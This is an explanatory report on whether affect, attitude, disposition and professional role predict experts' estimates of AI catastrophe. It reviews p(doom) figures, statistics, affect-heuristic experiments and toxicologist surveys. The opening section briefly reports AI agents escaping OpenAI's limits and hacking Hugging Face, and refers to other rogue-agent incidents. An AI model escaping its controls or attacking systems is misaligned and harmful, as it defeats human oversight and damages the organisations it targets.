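# Affect and disposition as predictors of expert estimates of AI catastrophe

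## What the estimates are and what might predict them

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often ask experts to estimate the probability that AI will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. People in the industry call this estimate "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The estimates range from almost zero to almost certain, even though the experts know the field and have seen much the same evidence. One suspicion is that the estimates vary with how people feel about technology, how hopeful they are in general, or what they do for a living. Psychologists, survey researchers and organisers of forecasting tournaments have each gathered evidence on part of this idea.

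Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun illustrate the disagreement. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction through AI over the next few decades at 10% to 20%. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about that outcome. He gives no figure there, and in the interview his "zero concerns" are about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) treats LeCun's probability as effectively zero and contrasts it with the 99% of Roman Yampolskiy, another AI researcher. If "not at all" means anything under 1%, Hinton's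 estimate is more than ten times LeCun's.

LeCun and Hinton also interpret the same events differently. In July 2026 AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and come from poor oversight and badly designed test environments. The Guardian reported the attack alongside remarks by Hinton, who said that people had dismissed rogue agents as science fiction a few years earlier, "And it's all happened."

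Each side can offer an explanation for the other's estimates. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and speaks of "paranoia" among those in AI labs who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. A critic could just as easily point out that LeCun is starting his own AI company. Such explanations are easy to make about one person. Researchers can test whether they hold across many experts, but only after settling what the estimates mean.

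### What a stated probability is

A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely an event is. It reflects their degree of belief at that time. Someone who says 10% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

Probability estimates for some events can be checked against how often those events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought similar discipline to political and economic forecasts by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford drily calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to check the forecasts if that happened, and survival would provide little evidence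 about whose forecast was better. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival 99%, and someone who said 20% gave survival 80%, so survival favours the lower forecast by only 99 to 80, or about 1.24 to 1.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" rather than a statistic. She points out that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of safety data, while extinction by AI has no such baseline. She is right about the missing data, but some hunches can still be better founded than others, just as an engineer can have better or worse reasons for doubting a new kind of bridge. The missing data does matter for the suspicion that feelings and jobs influence the estimates, because experience will not correct an estimate that has drifted with the expert's mood or surroundings.

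Smaller disasters may provide a partial check on these estimates. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The small losses are observable, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the large ones from them. That inference is also a judgment, because a good record of forecasting thousand-death accidents is not direct evidence of accuracy about an event a million times larger.

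People also use the numbers for different purposes. Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in 2011 as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of selected quotations that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes Legg's reply. It also includes Hinton's 2024 statement that his personal estimate of the existential threat was more than 50%, well above the range that newspapers usually attribute to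 him. A single figure from one person is therefore a rough measure of that person's view.

### Catastrophe, extinction and other outcomes

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking experts about different events. The forecasting studies define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, roughly 800 million people at today's population. This report uses that definition unless it gives another threshold. Extinction means the end of the human species. Almost any extinction would include a catastrophe, except a decline so slow that less than a tenth of the people alive die in any five-year period. A consistent forecaster should therefore consider catastrophe at least as probable as extinction.

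Many published figures fit neither definition. In a 2022 survey, 738 attendees of two academic AI conferences estimated the chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Because extinction was only an example, respondents had to decide for themselves what else was bad enough to count.

| Whose figure | Event | Period | Stated probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
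| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within the next decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline | 25% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | The same ten years | 46% | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
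| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | About 20% | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a 20% chance that most people die and a 46% chance that humanity loses something it cannot get back. The larger figure also covers futures in which most people live. If one person had given only the first figure and another only the second, a reader would think the second person was more than twice as worried, even though the two could agree on everything.

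Amodei may think extinction is less likely than Hubinger does, even though his 25% is the higher figure. Both work at the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei's figure is the probability that things go really badly, which includes outcomes other than extinction. If he thought one in five of those outcomes would end in extinction (an invented number), his probability of extinction would be 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, which is less than half of Hubinger's.

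Differences in deadlines distort comparisons between estimates just as much. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's ten-year forecast correctly but then paraphrases it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", about four years away. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% over four years and about 54% by 2100. Few forecasters expect a constant risk, but the arithmetic shows how much a figure can change with the deadline even when the underlying belief stays the same. Christiano's figures cover the period after someone builds powerful AI, so they can't be compared with a calendar forecast unless he also says when, and whether, he expects that to happen.

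### Four candidate predictors

A predictor is a variable that correlates with the estimate, meaning that people who score high on it tend to give higher or lower estimates than people who score low. Four candidates recur in the research, and writers on AI often conflate them.

Affect is the quick feeling that something is good or bad. It comes before deliberation and can pass within minutes. When people use that feeling to judge how risky or useful something is, psychologists call it the affect heuristic. A feeling may also affect whether someone looks at the evidence at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years,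 he could face his small grandson without working to reduce it. That discomfort kept him from forming a view, which is different from pushing a view up or down. Estimates also don't always follow wishes. Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, "because I'll be so much happier", and still arrived at around 20%.

An attitude toward AI is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of it. It lasts longer than momentary affect and may rest on years of thought about what the technology is good for, so it can overlap with the estimate of catastrophe. If a researcher measured attitude by asking whether AI is dangerous, and found that it predicted the stated probability of catastrophe, the result would show only that people answer two questions about the same belief similarly.

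Disposition is a stable personal tendency, such as optimism, that shows across many subjects. Someone who is hopeful only about AI has a favourable attitude toward AI, whereas someone with an optimistic disposition is also hopeful about pandemics, the economy and the weather. To measure disposition, researchers therefore have to ask about subjects unrelated to AI.

Professional role is the kind of work and employer a person has, and it is the only one of the four that an outsider can learn from a CV. Work and employer can vary independently. Field's questionnaire asked respondents to choose between academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher or professional. Hubinger, who leads a safety research team inside a company, could truthfully have chosen either of the last two.

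Marta, a hypothetical engineer, is cheerful by temperament, dislikes AI companies and works for one. If optimists give low estimates, her disposition predicts a low one, and if company engineers do too, so does her job. Her dislike is harder to interpret, because she may think the technology is excellent but the firms that sell it are reckless. Her answer to a survey question as vague as "How do you feel about AI?" could reflect either opinion. One morning she reads that some AI agents have escaped their test environment, and for an hour everything to do with AI feels sinister to her. The news has changed her affect but not her attitude, temperament or employer.

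Suppose Marta now says 15%. We can't tell from that number which of the four factors influenced it, or whether any did. To separate their effects, researchers need many experts with different combinations of the four, such as gloomy people at companies and cheerful people in safety research. If nearly every company engineer in a sample were cheerful, no analysis of that sample could separate the effect of temperament from that of employer.

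### Medians, correlations and odds

The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. For estimates of AI catastrophe, the two can differ widely. If five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 18.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 80% to 99%, the mean rises to 22.4% and the median doesn't change. Real answers are about as lopsided. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, Shendruk notes that answers on extinction by AI ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, while no group's median exceeded 4.75%.

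Some surveys instead report the share of respondents whose estimates reach a given threshold. In the 2022 conference survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 48% is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the risk, and because it is less than half, the median estimate was below 10%.

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship. It is calculated from each person's distance from the group mean on both variables, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean). Multiplying each person's two distances and averaging the products over everyone gives *r*, which ranges from −1 to +1. It is positive when people above the mean on one variable tend to be above it on the other, negative when they tend to be below it, and near zero when there is no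 straight-line pattern.

The square of *r* is the share of the variance that the predictor accounts for, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Field mapped experts' beliefs about AI and drew a line between two beliefs only if *r* was at least 0.25 and the correlation was unlikely to be due to chance. At an *r* of 0.25, one belief accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. An *r* of 0.5, which psychologists would consider large, accounts for 25%.

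Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 50% is 1 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. Odds are useful here because differences in percentage points obscure large relative differences between small probabilities. Going from 0.1% to 1% and going from 50% to 50.9% are both increases of 0.9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about ten and the second barely changes them. The odds for Yampolskiy's 99% are 891 times the odds for Hinton's 10%. Some respondents answer exactly zero, which is awkward for analysts because no finite multiple of zero odds equals a nonzero estimate.

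A variable "predicts" an estimate if the two are correlated, whether or not the variable causes or distorts the estimate. Shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren in this sense, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. A correlation between feeling and estimate has several possible explanations, one of which is that the estimate causes the feeling. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at three leading AI companies had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly of their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. A survey of these people would probably find dread and high estimates together, but the correlation would not show which came first.

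## The affect heuristic and the experiments behind it

Psychologists have tested experimentally whether feelings change judgments of risk, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and cigarettes. The experiments began with a puzzle about how people judge risks and benefits.

### An unexpected correlation

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Their study and later ones found that people tend to see little risk in things they consider very beneficial. People usually rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking as the reverse.

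*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains why a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is odd. The benefit of roller blades is an entertaining afternoon and the risk is a collision with a car, and you can infer little about one from the other. If anything, risk and benefit should be positively correlated across activities, because useful activities can be safe or dangerous, while societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and smoking is a long-standing exception to that tendency.

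The inverse pattern is also less regular than later summaries suggest. *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984), a study of 159 people and 15 health-related items, found that the direction of the relationship depended on the item. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online. As in the original, some participants judged only benefits and others only risks, with instructions to ignore the other quality. The published averages for the 30 items give a correlation between risk and benefit of about 0.06, which is close to zero. Nuclear power scored high on both. Without handguns and smoking, which scored low on benefit and high on risk, the correlation rises to about 0.27.

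The strong inverse correlations come from studies in which the same people rate both risk and benefit, usually quickly. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants spent about 90 minutes on the whole study and had to rank all 30 items before scoring any of them. The two kinds of study differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but the inverse relation is clearly not a fixed feature of how people think about hazards.

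### How one feeling could supply both answers

In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic proposed that the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit could be explained by how people evaluate an activity overall. They asked people to rate activities for risk and benefit, and on scales such as good–bad and nice–awful. People tended to judge the activities they liked as safe and useful, and those they disliked as dangerous and useless.

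Finucane and colleagues turned this into a model of how people make the judgment. Over a lifetime of experience, people come to attach good or bad feelings to their mental images of things. The words "nuclear power" bring up some of those images, perhaps a cooling tower or Chernobyl, along with the feelings. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is could recall accident rates and weigh them, but it is easier to go by the feeling. If the feeling is bad, they answer "very risky", and when then asked how beneficial nuclear power is, they answer "not very". The two answers are inversely related because both come from the same feeling, even if the person knows of no connection between the dangers of nuclear power and its uses.

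This shortcut is the affect heuristic. The feeling involved is much weaker than terror. Slovic, Peters and colleagues call it a "faint whisper of emotion" in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*. Such feelings helped people decide which animals and which water to avoid long before probability theory existed, and Slovic and colleagues argue that analysis itself goes wrong without some guidance from feeling. They don't regard the heuristic as a defect, but they accept that it can mislead, for instance when an advertiser manipulates the feeling.

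The model makes two testable predictions. People with less time to think should rely more on the feeling, so their risk and benefit ratings should be more strongly negatively correlated. Information about only the risk or only the benefit should change the feeling, and so shift the rating of the other.

### Time pressure and one-sided information

To test the prediction about time, Finucane and colleagues recruited 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia. The students rated 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and eating beef, for risk and for benefit on seven-point scales. A computer assigned 28 students to a time limit of 5.2 seconds per item, after which a yellow sign flashed and the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

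Ratings of risk and benefit were inversely related in both groups, somewhat more strongly under time pressure. The researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings dominated the results. The average was −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it. Finucane and colleagues describe this difference as approaching significance, on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. They also tested, for each item, whether students who thought it riskier thought it less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the inverse relation was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it.

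Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure. That is a fair description of some items but not of the average student. The students without time pressure also answered quickly, taking 127 seconds over the 23 risk ratings, or about 5.5 seconds each, against 4.4 seconds for those under time pressure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what happens to the correlation when someone thinks about the question for an hour or over a career.

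The test of one-sided information used more than 200 students at the University of Oregon. (The paper gives the sample as 213, but its four groups add up to 219.) The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short one-sided text about each, and rated them again. One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and the fourth that the benefits were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described freedom from oil imports and an almost unlimited supply but didn't mention safety.

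The text that described nuclear power as low in risk lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention any benefits. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the change in the rating that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with the change in the other rating.

Individual students followed the predicted pattern less consistently than the averages did. Each student read three texts, which gave Finucane and colleagues 657 cases to examine. In 331 of these, about half, the text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction. Among those 331, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. The full sequence that the model describes therefore occurred in a little under a quarter of all cases. The averages show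 a real tendency, but you could not have confidently predicted what happened to one student's view of the benefit from a change in her view of the risk.

### What survived replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) repeated the experiment on one-sided information with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and registered their methods and analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Across the twelve combinations, the correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British, a little stronger than in 2000.

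Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on the rating they did not address:

| Text says | Rating it does not address | Predicted change | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their benefit ratings but didn't judge it riskier. The original results from 2000 hint at the same failure, since the only two combinations that went against the prediction were low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to stir much feeling. Alternatively, people may have corrected the feeling using their knowledge that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

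The effect is real, at roughly half a point to one point out of ten, and what people hear about danger changes their view of the benefits more readily than the reverse. Efendic and colleagues didn't repeat the time-pressure experiment, so the evidence on time pressure still comes from the 54 students in Australia.

### Moods from elsewhere

In these experiments, information about the hazard produced the feeling, so it is hard to separate the effect of the feeling from that of the information. A cleaner test would be to change people's mood with something unrelated to the hazard and measure whether their estimates of danger change.

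In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of someone's death and then estimate how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur. The sad report raised estimates for all of them. The increase was no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story, though Johnson and Tversky had expected it to be. A cheerful story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. The information in the stories is unlikely to explain these changes, because someone who reads about one fatal fire learns almost nothing about how common leukaemia is.

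Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, argued that fear and anger affect estimates of danger in opposite ways, although both are bad moods. They associated fear with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. They reported that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and avoided gambles, while angry people estimated risks optimistically and accepted gambles, much as happy people did. They found this both in people who were habitually fearful or angry and in people who had been made fearful or angry in an experiment.

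The replication had mixed results. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, measured habitual emotions in 780 American adults. Each participant compared their own chances of 23 future events, such as getting cancer or winning an award, with those of similar people, on a scale from −4 to 4. Lu and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how optimism varied with each emotion when the others stayed the same. In line with the pattern Lerner and Keltner described, one extra point on the fear scale went with 0.21 points less optimism, one point of anger with 0.22 points more, and one point of happiness with 0.34 points more.

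Anger went with optimism only after the calculation controlled for fear. The plain correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15, so angrier participants were on the whole slightly less optimistic. Habitually angry people are often habitually fearful as well (the correlation was 0.54). If experts resemble these participants, a guess that an angry expert would give a low estimate of danger would be wrong more often than right.

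The opposition between fear and anger also disappeared when Lu and colleagues looked only at misfortunes such as cancer, car accidents and lawsuits. Both emotions were associated with higher estimates of one's own chances of such events, and happiness with lower ones. Johnson and Tversky's simpler account, in which bad feelings raise estimates of bad outcomes, fits these results better. That account is also more relevant to estimates of AI risk, because catastrophe is a bad event.

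Lu and colleagues did not repeat Lerner and Keltner's experiment that induced emotions, so they tested only the emotions that people habitually feel, which would usually be called disposition rather than affect. Evidence on passing moods is thinner and less consistent. Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they felt at the time and found a slightly stronger inverse relation between risk and benefit among those who felt better. They cite an earlier study by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues in which a bad mood strengthened the relation. Both results could be true, because Västfjäll's team induced the mood and few of Efendic's participants felt bad, but together they don't firmly establish how a passing mood alters the relation.

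### Other explanations of the inverse relation

Mood experiments suggest that feelings can affect how dangerous people judge something to be. They don't show that feelings explain why a particular person sees high risk and low benefit in the same technology, because at least three other processes would produce the same pattern.

Ordinary good reasoning could also explain why people change their rating of a technology's benefits after reading about its risks. A drug with fewer side effects is safer, and also more useful because doctors can give it to more patients. Someone who learns that nuclear plants rarely fail might sensibly conclude that they deliver more electricity. Finucane and colleagues assumed that a purely analytical reader would not change the benefit rating after reading about risk. That assumption holds only if the reader sees no connection between risk and benefit, and for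 many technologies there is one.

People may also rate net benefit when they are asked for gross benefit. Suppose a student puts the good that nuclear power does at 8 and the harm at 3, and takes "how beneficial is it?" to mean "how beneficial on balance?" She answers 5. She then reads that the harm is smaller than she thought, lowers it to 2 and answers 6. Her benefit rating has risen without any influence from feeling. Finucane and colleagues concede that this kind of subtraction could explain Alhakami and Slovic's correlations. They designed their own experiments to rule it out, but the one on one-sided information doesn't, because a person who subtracts harm from benefit would show the shift they predicted. The time-pressure experiment is better evidence against subtraction, which takes effort, so hurried people should do less of it. Fox-Glassman and Weber's data also fit the subtraction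 explanation, since their instructions asked explicitly for gross benefits and gross risks and the correlation was near zero.

The wording of the scales may also explain the inverse correlation between perceived risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Both scales would then measure approval, so people who rated something high on one would tend to rate it low on the other.

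Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist of risk, raised a similar objection to the word "affect" in 2006, arguing that researchers in this tradition usually measure attitudes but describe the results as if they had measured emotions. Alhakami and Slovic's scales are open to this objection, because a toxicologist can rate a pesticide as bad after reading many studies of it, without feeling anything. The "dread" question in the 1978 study, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reused, has a comparable weakness. Participants rated whether a risk is one that "people have great dread for", so a calm participant could give nuclear power the highest rating because other people fear it.

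Slovic's group had a partial answer to Sjöberg before he wrote. Their definition of affect already covered both a feeling and the good or bad quality a person sees in something, and Finucane and colleagues noted that the two tend to go together. Slovic and colleagues also say their experiments demonstrate that affect influences judgment directly and isn't merely a response to an earlier analysis. But neither experiment measured participants' feelings between introducing the text or time limit and collecting the ratings. Hurried people might just as well have been relying on opinions they already held. Researchers who had earlier studied social stereotypes under time pressure, cited by Finucane and colleagues, interpreted their own results this way.

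Efendić and colleagues replicated the effect but are more cautious about its cause than its discoverers were. They say that neither their data nor the original data show that feeling links the ratings of risk and benefit. In their exploratory analysis, the texts changed the rating they didn't address partly by changing the one they did, as one would expect if people reasoned from risk to benefit. They also cite a 2021 study by Efendić in which risk judgments depended more on how easily people could recall examples than on their feelings.

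Sjöberg's objection therefore still applies to the correlations, and the experiments only partly answer it. Johnson and Tversky's result is the hardest for him to explain, because a sad story about a stranger shouldn't change anyone's considered attitude to leukaemia.

### Ratings are not probabilities

Nearly all of these studies asked for ratings rather than probabilities, so no future event could show a risk rating of 7 out of 10 to be wrong. Two people can also give the same rating with different things in mind. Katherine Fox-Glassman, who reviewed a planned replication of the 1978 study, noted that people might judge risks by lives lost and benefits by money, or might consider the risk to those exposed but the benefit to everybody (her review is in Chambers 2022, *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*).

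The experimental effects therefore can't be converted into effects on a stated probability. If an alarming article moved an AI researcher's risk rating from 6 to 7, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe might have risen from 1% to 1.2%, or to 10%. Johnson and Tversky came closer by asking people to estimate frequencies, but only for familiar causes of death, for which true figures exist. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare their own chances with other people's, which doesn't yield a probability.

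Feelings are likely to be especially unhelpful when probabilities are small. Slovic and colleagues, drawing on work by George Loewenstein and others, observe that the thought of winning a lottery feels much the same whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. If a feeling barely changes when the probability changes a thousandfold, an expert who relied on it could give almost any estimate from 0.01% to 10%.

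But people can also have a strong feeling without letting it change their probability estimate. Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean and let them choose which bowl to draw from. One bowl held ten beans, one of them red, and another held a hundred, of which, for example, seven were red. Many chose the bowl of a hundred. They told the experimenters that they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Their feeling determined their choice, but they could have given the correct probability of winning if asked.

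## Whether experts in other fields judge risk by feeling, values and employer

Most participants in those experiments were students or members of the public with no special knowledge of nuclear power or pesticides. Experts may have less need to rely on feeling. A toxicologist, for example, may know what dose of a pesticide makes rats ill. Since 1988, psychologists have surveyed toxicologists, nuclear scientists and other specialists to find out whether such knowledge removes the patterns seen in laypeople.

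The surveys provide evidence on whether experts judge risks differently from lay people and whether experts' judgments differ by employer, discipline and values. A difference alone would not show that anyone is wrong, because that requires a correct answer to compare the judgments with, and few of the studies have one.

### Toxicologists and the public

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. (The survey was first published in 1992 under Neil's former surname, Kraus.) The most important difference concerned dose. Toxicologists believed that toxicity depends on the dose and that any substance is toxic in a large enough amount. The public tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and to think even a small exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to cause harm, though they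 recognised that dose matters for prescription drugs.

For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a similar questionnaire to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993. They compared the 150 replies with interviews of 1,506 members of the Canadian public. The public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high risk" for 36 of 38 hazards. Of the toxicologists, 94% rejected the idea that chemicals are either safe or dangerous. Even so, about 30% said they try hard to avoid chemicals in their daily lives, which surprised the researchers.

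Toxicologists and the public also responded differently when a statement about animal studies mentioned cancer. In Canada, 66.0% of toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. Only 51.3% agreed that if a study shows a chemical causing cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Among the public, agreement rose from 60.3% on the general statement to 82.3% on the one about cancer.

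Experts and lay people disagree about risk partly because they use the word differently. Slovic (2010) explains in *The Psychology of Risk* that experts' risk ratings closely follow the number of deaths a hazard causes each year, while lay people also consider things like catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. In one comparison, lay people ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and experts ranked it 20th. When researchers ask lay people to estimate annual deaths instead, their answers are fairly similar to the technical estimates, so the two groups can agree about how many people nuclear power kills and still disagree about how risky it is.

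### Employers and disciplines

Toxicologists also disagreed with one another, partly by employer. In the American survey, 22% of those in industry agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans, compared with 48.9% in universities and 52.7% in government. Neil and colleagues called this an "affiliation bias".

The Canadian survey repeated the question, as did *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996), a survey of the British Toxicology Society to which 312 of 857 members replied. The table shows the share of toxicologists who agreed with each statement.

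| Country | Employer | Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | University | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Canada | Government | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| Canada | Industry | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Britain | University | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Britain | Government | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Britain | Industry | 51.7% | 29.7% |

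On the statement about cancer, the gap between university and industry toxicologists is 16 percentage points in Canada and 10 in Britain. With groups this small, either gap would appear by chance more than one time in ten if employers made no difference. But industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in all three countries, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as academics did in Canada, and more than academics did in Britain. But when the statement mentioned a finding of cancer, agreement in industry was 26 points lower in Canada and 22 points lower in Britain. Among academics, it was 13 points lower in Canada and slightly higher in Britain.

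This looks like reluctance to accept results that are bad for business, but there is also a scientific reason to discount a positive result. Laboratories give animals very large doses, and 85.5% of all the British toxicologists agreed that such studies overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. An industry toxicologist who distrusts a finding of cancer may be applying a view that most of the profession shares.

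British academics also rated most hazards as riskier than their colleagues in industry did. The share who chose "moderate" or "high" risk was more than 15 percentage points higher among academics for prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. Loyalty to an employer might explain the ratings of drugs and workplace pollution, but a chemical company has no obvious reason to want its toxicologists to worry less about suntanning. A more general difference in outlook between the two groups would fit these ratings better.

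The toxicologists' sex and type of work also varied by employer. Women made up 38.1% of the British academics but 22.9% of the industry toxicologists. Academics did more research and less testing than people in industry. Slovic and colleagues conclude that they can't separate these causes. Their British paper refers to affiliation "effects" rather than bias, which is a better description because none of the surveys established which group was right.

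Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, asked 19 senior managers at one large British chemical company similar questions. The managers saw even less risk than the British toxicologists did. This sample is too small to show whether running a chemical company makes people worry less about chemicals or whether people who already worry less are more likely to be promoted to senior management.

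*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations, for private research laboratories or as business consultants.

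The differences between disciplines were statistically significant, but in a sample of a thousand even modest differences can be significant. Their cause is uncertain. Biologists know more about what radiation does to cells, and engineers know more about what keeps waste inside its container, so each group may give most weight to the part of the problem it understands. People who worry about harm to living things may also be more likely to choose biology.

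### Gender and values

Women in the British survey were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as moderate or high risks. The gap was largest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. Burning fossil fuels was the only hazard that men rated slightly higher. In Canada, the 33 women who replied also tended to give higher ratings than the 115 men, especially for asbestos and breast implants.

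Researchers had found the same difference among the public, and some had suggested that it arises because women know less about science, which schools and universities discourage them from studying. Slovic points out that this can't explain the ratings of women who are toxicologists. He also cites a study by Barke and colleagues in which female physical scientists judged nuclear risks higher than male physical scientists did.

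Biology doesn't explain the pattern well either. In a survey of 1,512 Americans that Slovic describes, white men rated risks much lower than white women did, but non-white men and women gave similar ratings. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. They tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of experts and authorities than the other respondents. Slovic suggests that people see less danger in technologies they control and benefit from. The survey wasn't designed to test that idea, and it doesn't show why male and female toxicologists differ.

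The toxicologists also said whether they agreed with various statements about general values, and the researchers correlated their answers with each person's average rating across all the hazards. Toxicologists who agreed that people in authority tend to abuse their power gave higher ratings (*r* = 0.25 in Canada and 0.27 in Britain), as did those who thought that treating people more equally would solve problems (0.20 and 0.12). Those who considered a high-technology society important for health and well-being gave slightly lower ratings (−0.14 and −0.12). The largest of these correlations accounts for about 7% of the variance in average ratings.

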